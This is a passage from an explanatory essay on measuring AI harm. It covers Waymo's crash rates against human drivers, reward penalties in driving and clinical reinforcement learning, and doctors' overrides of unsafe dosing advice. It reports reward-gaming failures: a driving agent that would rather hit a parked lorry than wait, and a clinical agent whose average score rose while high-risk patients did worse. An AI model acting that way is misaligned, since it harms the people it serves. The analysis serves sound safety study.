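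A benchmark based on people driving newer cars still includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard "way too low". Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than people doesn't make a system "safe", and they distinguish comparisons with how people actually drive from comparisons with how well a person could drive. The first comparison shows what happens if driverless taxis replace today's drivers. The second would show whether a sober, attentive driver could have avoided the remaining crashes, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

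A stricter standard has precedents, such as commercial aviation. The National Academies point out that the risk society tolerates depends on the setting, and that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work it out together. At the 2022 death rate, someone who flew on a commercial jet every day could expect a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years. An airline could not defend a much worse record by showing that driving is more dangerous.

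The evidence also covers just one company. Waymo's competitors publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey described Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Infobae reports his warning that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

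### Why deaths are hard to compare

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. So many miles are needed because deaths are rare per mile, even when people drive. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to produce such a result.

Suppose people die at a rate of r per mile, and a fleet drives n miles. If the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that it causes no deaths is

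e^(−rn)

To be 95 percent confident that the fleet is no worse than people, this chance has to fall to 5 percent, which happens when rn is about 3. The fleet therefore has to drive about

n = 3/r

miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. At the 2022 rate of 1.34 in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, the answer is about 224 million. At 1.1, the low end of the recent range, it is 273 million.

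Waymo's 271 million miles seem to be almost exactly enough, but the formula assumes no deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by late August 2026. In two of them, a human driver hit an empty Waymo car from behind. In the third, in Dallas, an SUV hit a pedestrian, who then collided with a Waymo car in the opposite lane. According to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, the Waymo car hit him, while Waymo says he struck the car's left rear as it slowed to about 5 mph. Westword reports that Waymo's cars were not considered at fault in any of the three crashes.

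Dropping these crashes while keeping the human benchmark unchanged would be unfair, because the benchmark also includes blameless drivers. Comparing them with the national death rate would also be unfair. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death in the national rate but involves two vehicles. Waymo's count includes any crash in which its car was hit, so it should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

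Figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a comparison between Waymo's taxis and human drivers. In the same cities, away from freeways, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's taxis would have been in about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. They were in at most two, since Dallas isn't one of the five cities in the data. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

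Each further fatal crash raises the number of miles a fleet needs. The requirement is about 3/r miles with no fatal crashes, 6.3/r with two and 7.8/r with three. If r is 2.2 per 100 million miles, three crashes would require roughly 350 million miles. Waymo said in an update that it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could pass that total in late 2026 if it has no more fatal crashes.

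Passing this test would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. If its true rate of fatal crashes were 20 percent lower than theirs, it would have to drive about 6.5 billion miles to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which would take 31 years at the present pace. A much larger improvement, like the one for serious injuries, would be detectable far sooner.

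### Training traffic to cause crashes

Developers can replay known accidents to assess how dangerous their software is before it kills anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These tests cover only accidents that people have already had, so they can't reveal failures unique to the software.

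In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) searched for new crashes. They used reinforcement learning to train the cars around the vehicle under test to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments most likely to cause a crash. Very little happens in most seconds of driving, so the researchers kept only the critical seconds in the training data. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

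Hostile traffic causes far more crashes than real traffic, so the raw crash rate is useless. The testers correct it by giving each crash a weight:

estimated crash rate = (1/N) × the sum of p/q over all crashes

N is the number of simulated encounters. For each crash, p is the probability that drivers in real traffic would behave as the surrounding cars did, and q is the probability of the same behavior in the simulator.

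Suppose one real driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously close, and the simulator raises this to one in 10. Each resulting crash then has a weight of 1/1,000. If 10,000 encounters produce 50 crashes, the estimate is 5 crashes per million encounters. With ordinary traffic, 10,000 encounters would contain about one dangerous cut-in and probably no crash. A tester would need an average of 200,000 encounters to see a crash.

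The faster estimate depends on p being accurate. If one real driver in 2,000 cuts in that closely, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and more simulation won't correct the error. Behaviour that the traffic model leaves out has a p of zero and never appears in the simulation. A model built from ordinary driving might not include a pedestrian thrown into the next lane by another car, which is how both the Cruise injury and the Dallas death began. To estimate deaths instead of crashes, the simulator also has to predict the speed of each impact and the injury it would cause.

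Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are so scarce in driving data that a learning system gets little information about them. This scarcity also affects the traffic model, because researchers have to estimate the probability of the rarest behaviour from the fewest examples. Accelerated tests are therefore better at finding dangerous situations for engineers to fix than at proving that a fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do.

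### New kinds of crash

An agent can cause less harm than people on average and still cause a kind of harm that people seldom do. Cruise's taxi pulled over with an injured woman under it, which few human drivers would do. The comparisons above don't include that injury, because Cruise was a different company and published too little mileage for anyone to calculate a rate.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. This lets it include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show whether any type has become more or less common per mile. If one type falls by a smaller percentage than crashes overall, its share rises even though fewer people are hurt.

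In Waymo's own figures, front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the injury crashes that happened, compared with about a sixth of those the benchmark predicts. There were still fewer of them than expected, 88 rather than 169. The results for head-on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag are more worrying. There were 9 against an expected 13, but the difference isn't statistically significant, so the company can't yet claim an improvement in one of the most dangerous types of collision.

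Supporters can reply that a death is equally bad whether a familiar mistake or a strange one caused it, which is a good reason to count all deaths together when deciding whether to use a system. But an engineer who wants to prevent the next death needs to know about the strange mistake, and three serious crashes are too few to show a pattern. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

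### Harm to other people

A system could also lower total harm by protecting its passengers at other people's expense. Pedestrians never agreed to take part, and they gain nothing from a safer ride. So far the data don't show this happening. Waymo's taxis were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

The benefit seems larger inside the taxi than outside it. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car fell by 95 percent, while crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82 percent. In about five out of six of Waymo's airbag crashes, only someone else's airbag deployed, compared with about one in three for human drivers.

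Rear-end collisions could explain part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers, but other drivers hit them from behind only 40 percent less often. The interval for the second figure is 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more. A taxi that brakes cautiously may avoid hitting anyone but surprise the driver behind it.

A crash in Denver in August 2026 shows how hard such cases are to settle. A driver hit a stopped car and pushed it into an empty Waymo taxi. According to Westword, both drivers said the taxi had stopped for no reason, while Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver who had been following too closely. The citation settles who was legally at fault, but it doesn't show whether a human driver in the taxi's place would have stopped.

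Robotaxis could also harm others by adding traffic, as Teoh and colleagues note. At Waymo's injury rate, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five times the miles it replaced to cause as many injury crashes as the human drivers would have. But if its passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, the robotaxi replaces no human driving, so all its crashes are additional.

### One mistake, thousands of cars

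A fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet on the same day, as the school bus violations showed, while a drunk driver endangers the people on one road. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working. Three cars did so in one incident on 5 November, and similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo suspended commercial freeway trips in every market.

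None of this affects the published comparison, which excludes freeways. Even on city streets, an average over several years would change slowly after a new fault. If an update made serious crashes ten times as likely, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about one every 16 days. Six weeks of crashes at that rate would lower the reduction shown on the dashboard only from 95 percent to about 91 percent.

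Waymo says that splitting the mileage by software version would leave too little data for reliable results, and that it assesses each version before release. Shared software also has an advantage, because a successful correction reaches every car, while retraining all human drivers would take far longer, but engineers have to find the fault first. California's regulator acted on the pattern in the construction zones without waiting for enough injuries to change an average.

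## Whether training rewards distinguish minor from fatal harm

Averages cause a similar problem in training, because an agent learns to increase its expected reward. If the penalty is the same for scraping a bumper and killing a pedestrian, training does not favor the scrape. Designers could grade the penalty by injury, much as car engineers rate hazards from S0 to S3. Whether this is necessary is disputed, since a flat penalty might be enough if the agent learns to avoid every collision.

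### What designers usually penalise

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) examines the rewards that researchers use to train driving agents. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision and zero otherwise. The review cites a dozen works that use this term, and criticizes it for penalizing a minor bump at low speed as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

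A few designers do grade collisions. Some vary the penalty according to whether the car hits a pedestrian, a vehicle or a fixed object. Others use the damage that a simulator calculates, which Abouelazm and colleagues consider extremely difficult to work out in real traffic. Another option is to use the car's speed at impact:

penalty = x × (speed² + 0.5)

The designer still has to choose x, and its size matters because the agent weighs the penalty against everything else in the reward. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each second it stands still and 100 points for a collision. If a parked lorry blocks the lane for three minutes, the agent loses 180 points by waiting, so, ignoring discounting, it does better by driving into the lorry. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. Grading the penalty could make it worse, because the agent would then lose very few points for a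 gentle push against the lorry.

They recommend a collision penalty that depends on how severe the collision is and who is hit, together with a continuous penalty for near misses. They also point out that ISO 26262 and its companion standard don't define safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward.

Severity is often missing outside driving too. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to August 2022 and identifies 178 risk factors, such as a robot falling into a hole. It rates each factor by its worst real-world outcome as none, low, medium, high or fatal, with a bruise counted as medium and a serious injury as high. It rates 67 factors "none" because the task was an abstract exercise. For 148 of the 178 factors, the main thing at risk was the agent itself, rather than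 a person or object nearby.

The "fatal" rating covers the destruction of a robot as well as human deaths. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues classified no risk factor as very rare (a probability below 1 percent), although they could not classify 35 factors. They also found no study that optimised for the worst case. A fatal crash is very rare and close to the worst case, so these papers offer little evidence about how to prevent one. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues urge researchers to list and rate a task's dangers, including any situation the agent must always avoid, before they design the reward.

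### A penalty based on the risk of death

Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, compared a flat penalty with a graded one. They trained two policies to control a car in the last moments before a crash. For the first policy, the penalty was 1 for each person involved in a collision. For the second, it was each person's estimated risk of death. If a car hits a pedestrian at v kilometres per hour, the estimate is

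P = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09v))

For a person inside a car, it is

P = (Δv / 71)⁴

where Δv is how much the collision changes that car's speed, in miles per hour. The table applies both formulas to three speeds.

| Impact speed, or change in speed for an occupant | Fixed penalty per person | Pedestrian's risk of death | Car occupant's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
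| 50 km/h | 1 | 8% | 4% |
| 80 km/h | 1 | 57% | 24% |

A pedestrian hit at 80 km/h is about 39 times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. Between those speeds, a penalty based on squared speed would rise only sevenfold, and a fixed penalty would not change.

The two rewards can favour opposite actions. Suppose the agent's car must either hit a pedestrian at 80 km/h or swerve into another car with two people inside, changing the other car's speed by 30 km/h. Ignoring anyone in the agent's car, the fixed penalty is 1 for hitting the pedestrian and 2 for hitting the other car, so it favours hitting the pedestrian. The graded penalty is 0.57 for the pedestrian and about 0.01 for the other car, so it favours swerving.

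These formulas are old. The pedestrian formula is based on 2,127 people in German accidents between 1999 and 2007, and the occupant formula dates from 1993. Both estimate only the risk of death, so hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h adds 0.015 to the penalty whether the pedestrian loses a leg or escapes serious injury.

### What the two policies did in the simulator

Porav and Newman trained and tested the policies in the CARLA simulator. In training, each emergency began 0.25 to 1.5 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at up to 108 km/h. A pedestrian might run into its path at up to 18 km/h, with up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians nearby. None of them could brake or swerve to avoid the collision.

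Both policies could steer as well as brake. The researchers ran the same tests on them and on a baseline that braked in a straight line, then scored every result with the injury formulas. The table gives the average risk, in percent, when half a second was left.

| Policy | Pedestrian, 36 km/h | Pedestrian, 72 km/h | Pedestrian, 108 km/h | Occupant, 72 km/h | Occupant, 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
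| Braking only | 0.89 | 5.40 | 6.08 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.17 | 2.46 | 2.86 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Injury-based penalty | 0.05 | 1.09 | 3.49 | 0.001 | 0.66 |

The percentages are low because they are averages over many tests, most of which can't have ended with the car hitting a pedestrian. A car that brakes as hard as it can from 108 km/h over the last 15 metres is still travelling at about 89 km/h, and the formula gives a 75 percent risk of death at that speed. The comparison between policies is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

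Much of the improvement came from steering. At 72 km/h, the policy with the fixed penalty more than halved the pedestrian risk, and the injury-based penalty more than halved it again. Grading the penalty by injury most clearly benefited people in cars. Their risk at 72 km/h was slightly higher with the fixed penalty than with braking alone, while the injury-based penalty almost eliminated it. The pattern was similar with 0.75 seconds left, when occupants' risk was 0.60 percent with braking, 0.75 percent with the fixed penalty and 0.12 percent with the injury-based one. The fixed-penalty policy may have swerved into traffic because its reward penalized a head-on crash no more than a glancing one.

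At 108 km/h with half a second left, the fixed penalty did better for both groups. This could be chance, since Porav and Newman give no margins of error. The pedestrian formula may also have contributed, because its curve flattens at high speed. Slowing from 80 to 70 km/h lowers the estimated risk of death by 22 percentage points, but slowing from 108 to 98 lowers it by only 7, so the agent gains less by braking.

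In the published results, both policies reduced the pedestrian risk to zero at every speed when the agent had at least one second to react. Grading the penalty mattered mainly when the agent had too little time to avoid the collision; otherwise, a flat penalty was enough.

The simulator also made the task easier than a real emergency. CARLA supplied images with each pixel already labelled as a pedestrian, a vehicle or part of the road, so the agent never had to recognise a person in the dark, as Uber's car in Tempe failed to do. Porav and Newman report that the agent's network takes about 100 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics card. At 72 km/h, a car travels 2 metres in 100 milliseconds.

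### Penalising danger before the impact

Porav and Newman's penalty applies only once a collision has happened. An agent can learn sooner if dangerous situations also cost something, and some newer rewards multiply the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, used this approach for a car crossing a junction. They estimate the probability from the time to collision, which is how long the two road users would take to meet:

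probability = (1 − time to collision / 1.5)²

With 1 second left the estimate is 0.11, with half a second it is 0.44, and above 1.5 seconds it is zero. The harm is the change in the agent's own speed:

harm = other mass / (own mass + other mass) × relative speed

The harm score understates the danger to pedestrians. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car slows by only 2.4 km/h. If it hits a stationary car of the same weight at that speed, it slows by 25 km/h, and the harm score is about ten times higher. Yet by Porav and Newman's formulas, the pedestrian has an 8 percent risk of dying, while each person in the two cars has a risk of about 0.2 percent.

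Lian and colleagues partly compensate by giving cyclists and pedestrians priority when safety goals conflict. At their test junction, a cyclist may run a red light while one car drives beside the agent and another follows a metre behind, so braking for the cyclist could cause a rear-end crash. All else being equal, the odds that training treats the cyclist as the critical danger are about 4.5 times those for the car beside the agent.

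The proposed method had collisions in 9 percent of 100 test episodes, compared with 23 percent for a standard method with safety constraints and 44 percent for the same algorithm without them. The results don't show whom the car hit or how fast it was going, so the share of collisions that would cause serious injury could have gone up or down.

Another design measures how deep into danger a car is heading. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained an agent to steer around an obstacle on a slippery road. They first define a number h that is positive if the car overlaps the obstacle or has lost stability, and negative if it is safe. They then estimate V, the highest value that h will reach in the near future even if the car is controlled as well as possible. This is called reachability analysis,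 because it asks which unsafe states a car could still be forced into. The cost is

cost = V / ε, limited to between 0 and 1

where ε sets how quickly the cost rises. At 54 km/h, a car on such a road needs about 38 metres to stop. When it is 20 metres from the obstacle, a collision count is still zero. But if the car can no longer steer around the obstacle, V is already positive, and so is the cost.

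Jiang and colleagues estimated V from more than 300 emergency manoeuvres by professional drivers. In simulation, the agent reached its target in every run, compared with 70 percent of runs for a version whose cost function covered only the present moment. Both versions avoided every collision. The researchers also tested the agent in a production car on a slippery track with stability control switched off. It swerved more smoothly than a conventional planner, and the car's peak rotation rate was about half as high.

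Less rotation could prevent a spin and a second crash. However, the cost function doesn't include an estimate of injury, and the separate collision penalty is fixed.

### How an average can hide a death

Even when the costs reflect injury, an agent that limits the average cost may accept a rare disaster. For example, suppose a robot arm could follow policy A, which breaks someone's finger in one shift out of ten, or policy B, which kills someone in one shift out of 1,000 and otherwise does no harm. If the designer sets the cost of a broken finger at 1 and the cost of a death at 50, the average cost per shift is 0.1 for policy A and 0.05 for policy B. A limit between those two values would allow policy B and rule out policy A.

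| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events per shift | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expected cost per shift | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Mean cost of the worst 10% of shifts | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% of shifts | 1 | 5 |

Both policies satisfy a limit of 0.1 on expected cost, and policy B, the deadly one, has the lower expected cost. The last two rows give the conditional value at risk, which is the mean cost of the worst cases. The worst 1 percent of 1,000 shifts is ten shifts. For policy B, one of these has a cost of 50 and the other nine have a cost of 0, so the mean is 5. For policy A, all ten have a cost of 1, so the mean is 1. Policy B therefore ranks below policy A on this measure, with a value five times as high.

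The result depends on how the designer sets up the measure. If it averages the worst 10 percent instead of the worst 1 percent, policy B looks safer again. Policy B also looks safer if the penalty for a death is only 1, because its worst 1 percent then averages 0.1. If the designer raised the penalty for a death above 100, the ordinary average would also rank policy B as more dangerous.

Looking only at the worst cases can hide how often minor harm occurs. If policy A broke a finger in every second shift, the mean harm in its worst 1 percent of shifts would still be 1. A designer could limit both the average harm across all shifts and the average in the worst ones.

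### Better averages in simulated clinics

Rare cases can also suffer when the reward does distinguish between outcomes. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical language model to question simulated patients and then choose what to do. In three separate tasks, it handled requests for repeat prescriptions, diagnosed chest or abdominal pain, and set the dose of a drug that prevents blood clots. The reward was

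value of the chosen action − 0.03 × number of questions

The reward for an action depended on the patient's hidden condition. For one patient with abdominal pain who needed emergency treatment, the best approach was to ask four questions and then treat, which earned 0.83. After training, the agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17. Each question reduced the reward by 0.03, so before these deductions treatment was worth 0.95 and admission 0.20. The difference of 0.75 equals the deduction for 25 questions, so the reward did penalise the missed emergency.

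| Task | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, after | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Prescriptions, before | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Prescriptions, after | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Dosing, before | −0.022 | 0.396 | 2.8 |
| Dosing, after | −0.012 | 0.627 | 1.4 |

In the first two tasks, the overall average score rose while results for high-risk patients got worse. In the prescription task, only 7 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so their lower scores reduced the overall average by 0.019, while asking 1.5 fewer questions per case raised it by 0.045.

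In dosing, by contrast, patients with a high risk of clots did better. Murphy and Saenz attribute this to the agent treating aggressively on little information, rather than to better judgement. Treating this way could cause bleeding in patients who didn't need the drug.

They also tried giving the agent extra reward in training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In diagnosis, this raised the overall average to 0.313 and brought the high-risk score back to 0.157, about where it had started. In the prescription task, it barely helped, and the high-risk score was still only 0.043. A third method trained questioning and decisions separately. It did better on high-risk diagnoses for a while but lost this advantage by the end of training, when the agent was asking five questions per case.

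The evidence about dangerous cases is limited, because the diagnosis test included only two high-risk patients and the prescription and dosing results come from one training run each. The researchers also chose the values, so a score of 0.17 doesn't correspond to any measured injury. The study does show that an average can improve while the few patients who most need the right decision do worse. Designers can also penalise specific dangerous actions, as researchers did with hazardous doses in the AI Clinician.

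### Objections to grading harm

The uncertainty of injury formulas is one objection to training on them. Porav and Newman's formula omits the pedestrian's age, the shape of the car and which part of the body it strikes, all of which affect the risk of death. Changing the formula's constant from 6.9 to 6.4 would also raise the estimated risk at 50 km/h from 8 percent to 13. Despite this uncertainty, hitting someone at 80 km/h is much worse than at 50, and a fixed penalty is the same for both. The uncertainty is more serious when an agent has to choose between two groups of people, because an error in either formula could reverse the choice. Porav and Newman present their formulas as replaceable, so a designer could substitute newer ones.

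A second problem is that severe events are rare, which hampers training as well as testing. If a policy kills someone in one episode out of 1,000, about 37 percent of training batches of 1,000 episodes contain no deaths. Suppose the penalty for a death is 10,000. The true average penalty is 10 per episode, but a batch with no deaths gives an average of 0, and a batch with two gives 20. The agent may then adjust its behaviour in response to these chance swings, which grow with the size of the penalty.

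Porav and Newman avoided this problem by starting every episode just before a collision, so their agent learned to brake and swerve in an emergency but could not learn to slow down beforehand. Slowing down earlier could matter more for a pedestrian. By Porav and Newman's formula, an impact at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h reduces the risk of death by more than four-fifths.

The hardest objection to graded rewards is that any such reward has to weigh one person's life against another's. Porav and Newman's penalty counts each expected death equally, whether passenger or pedestrian. Some people would give pedestrians priority, while a buyer might expect the car to protect its passengers first. Older people are more likely to die in a collision at a given speed, so making the formula more accurate by including age could lead a car to steer towards a younger person.

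Porav and Newman say there is no obviously correct answer and decline to offer one. But a company that trains such an agent has to choose a reward, and even a simple count of people ranks the outcomes. In the earlier example, that count favours hitting the pedestrian at 80 km/h over a crash with a car whose two occupants each have a 0.5 percent risk of dying.

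## Which dosing errors are severe, and whether doctors stop them

Most agents in medicine only recommend a treatment, and a doctor decides whether to give it. That usually limits the harm, as Amodei and colleagues argued, but the doctor must recognise a dangerous recommendation and have time to reject it. Nobody can check a driving agent's choice in this way, because it may have only half a second to brake or steer.

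Researchers studying sepsis have counted how often an agent recommends hazardous doses and have watched doctors respond to dangerous advice. Insulin pumps are a harder case because they give doses day and night without a doctor checking each one.

### Fluids, vasopressors and blood pressure

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs get too little blood. Doctors first give fluids through a vein to refill the circulation. If fluids alone can't maintain the pressure, the patient is in septic shock and also needs vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, put hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40 percent.

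Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 millimetres of mercury. They usually give at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. But Habli and colleagues explain that a single target no longer seems right for every patient, and that doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

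Too much or too little of either vasopressors or fluid can kill. Vasopressors act within minutes, so an overdose can cause a stroke before anyone next checks the patient. Too little of either treatment deprives the organs of oxygen, and the damage grows the longer blood pressure stays low. Excess fluid usually builds up over hours or days and can fill the lungs. The severity of a dosing error therefore depends on how long it lasts as well as how large it is.

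### Four hazardous choices

The AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London, learned from intensive care records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors. It uses 48 features of a patient's record to pick one of 25 dose combinations. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), written by two of the researchers, the agent had no fixed rules to stop it choosing obviously dangerous doses.

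In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked specialists to define four such choices, then looked for those choices in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. All pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury.

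| Hazardous choice | Patient's condition | Dose | Possible harm | How often doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving low pressure untreated | Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Organ failure, death | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean pressure above 95 | The highest dose, over 0.65 micrograms per kilogram a minute | Organ failure, bleeding, stroke | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
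| Withholding fluid | Mean pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | Continued low pressure in a patient who probably lacks fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Too much fluid | Mean pressure 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure 15 or more | The highest dose, over 240 mL an hour | Fluid build-up, a known risk for organ failure | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

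The same decision can meet more than one definition, so the counts in the last column don't add up to a total. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated in nearly three-quarters of their hazardous decisions. They gave too much vasopressor much less often, although far more patients had high blood pressure than low.

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in all four situations, though the difference for withholding fluid was small enough to be due to chance. Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of blood pressure thresholds, because doctors have no agreed cutoff for dangerously low or high pressure.

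### What the penalty changed

The researchers then retrained the agent with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, a figure they found by trial and error. The new reward is in effect

reward = survival reward − 30 × number of hazardous choices

The table compares the results over all 984,269 decision points in the data.

| Who chose the dose | Hazardous choices | Share of all decisions |
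|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

The retrained agent made 12 percent fewer hazardous choices than the doctors, but only about 6 percent (1,150) fewer than the original agent.

A penalty discourages the agent from choosing a hazardous dose but doesn't forbid it. Suppose the agent earns 100 points if the patient survives and loses 100 if the patient dies. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth 2 points on average, so a 30-point penalty offsets a gain of 15 percentage points. If the records suggest that a hazardous dose improves survival by more than that, the agent will still choose it.

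Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients whose organs were otherwise working fairly well. Many of those patients would have survived anyway, so an agent trained on their records may wrongly estimate that the lack of treatment helped them.

The agent's information about each patient may also be too coarse. The original AI Clinician sorted patients into groups with similar readings and chose one dose for each group. If the retrained version does the same, a group can include one patient with a pressure of 53 and another with 57. A dose that suits most of the group may be hazardous for a few.

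The retrained agent made a sensible change by recommending low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to treat low blood pressure that the original agent had left untreated. Its estimated score fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new reward includes penalties. The doctors' policy scored about 0 under the original reward. These scores depend on the disputed claim that the AI Clinician improves survival.

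The penalty is also fixed, like the collision penalty in many driving rewards. An agent loses the same 30 points whether it briefly leaves a patient at a pressure of 54 or 35.

A fixed rule outside the policy could eliminate some hazardous choices. For example, it could block any recommendation of the highest vasopressor dose when blood pressure is above 95. Low pressure is harder to handle this way, because a rule that requires treatment still leaves the software to choose the dose. Rules also depend on correct readings. If a faulty sensor shows 50 when the true pressure is 90, a rule that requires treatment could cause an overdose.

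### What a hazardous label measures

In these counts, a choice is hazardous if the dose meets a written definition. Festor and colleagues didn't check whether patients who received such doses were harmed, and they couldn't observe what would have happened to patients under the agent's doses. So we don't know how many injuries, if any, the retrained agent would prevent by making 2,560 fewer hazardous choices.

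Some of the doctors' apparently dangerous choices were probably deliberate. Patients with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed vessels. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but some dying patients probably remained in the data, and leaving their low blood pressure untreated may have been good care. Including both groups makes the doctors look more dangerous than they were and the agent look better by comparison.

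The four definitions also miss dangerous changes from one dose to the next. Habli and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician ignores earlier states when it chooses a dose, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressors that go against usual practice. Suppose a patient's blood pressure stays at 70, and the AI Clinician recommends a high dose in the morning and none four hours later. Neither recommendation meets any of the definitions, but stopping the drug abruptly could make the patient's blood pressure collapse.

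The agent also lacks other information, because a hospital's records don't capture every way a body gains and loses fluid. It may recommend more fluid for a patient when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. Festor and colleagues list further hazards they had not yet included, such as giving a large amount of fluid to someone with heart failure.

These gaps are a good reason to keep a doctor in charge, because the doctor can see swollen legs, knows about the bleeding in the brain and can ask why a blood test looks odd. This only helps if the doctor checks the recommendation before approving it.

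### Thirty-eight doctors and a mannequin

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a mock intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis.

For each patient, a doctor examined the mannequin and the chart, then chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Next, a screen showed a recommendation, and the doctor chose again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

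The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves, rather than taking them from the AI Clinician or another agent, so that every doctor would face comparable advice. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with an extreme underdose or overdose. One unsafe recommendation sharply increased the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. The doctors knew that the system had passed tests on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients.

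| Response | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the dose | 83% | 29% |
| Would stop the dose or wanted a second opinion | 92% | not reported |
| Wanted a second opinion after seeing the advice | 57% | 36% |
| Average number of times their gaze settled on the AI screen | 960 | 700 |

Doctors would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead. The 95 percent interval for the share they stopped is 75 to 91 percent. The study's abstract reports that doctors "rejected" 92 percent of the unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where the doctor only asked for help. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice too. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and on a real ward the colleague may be busy or asleep.

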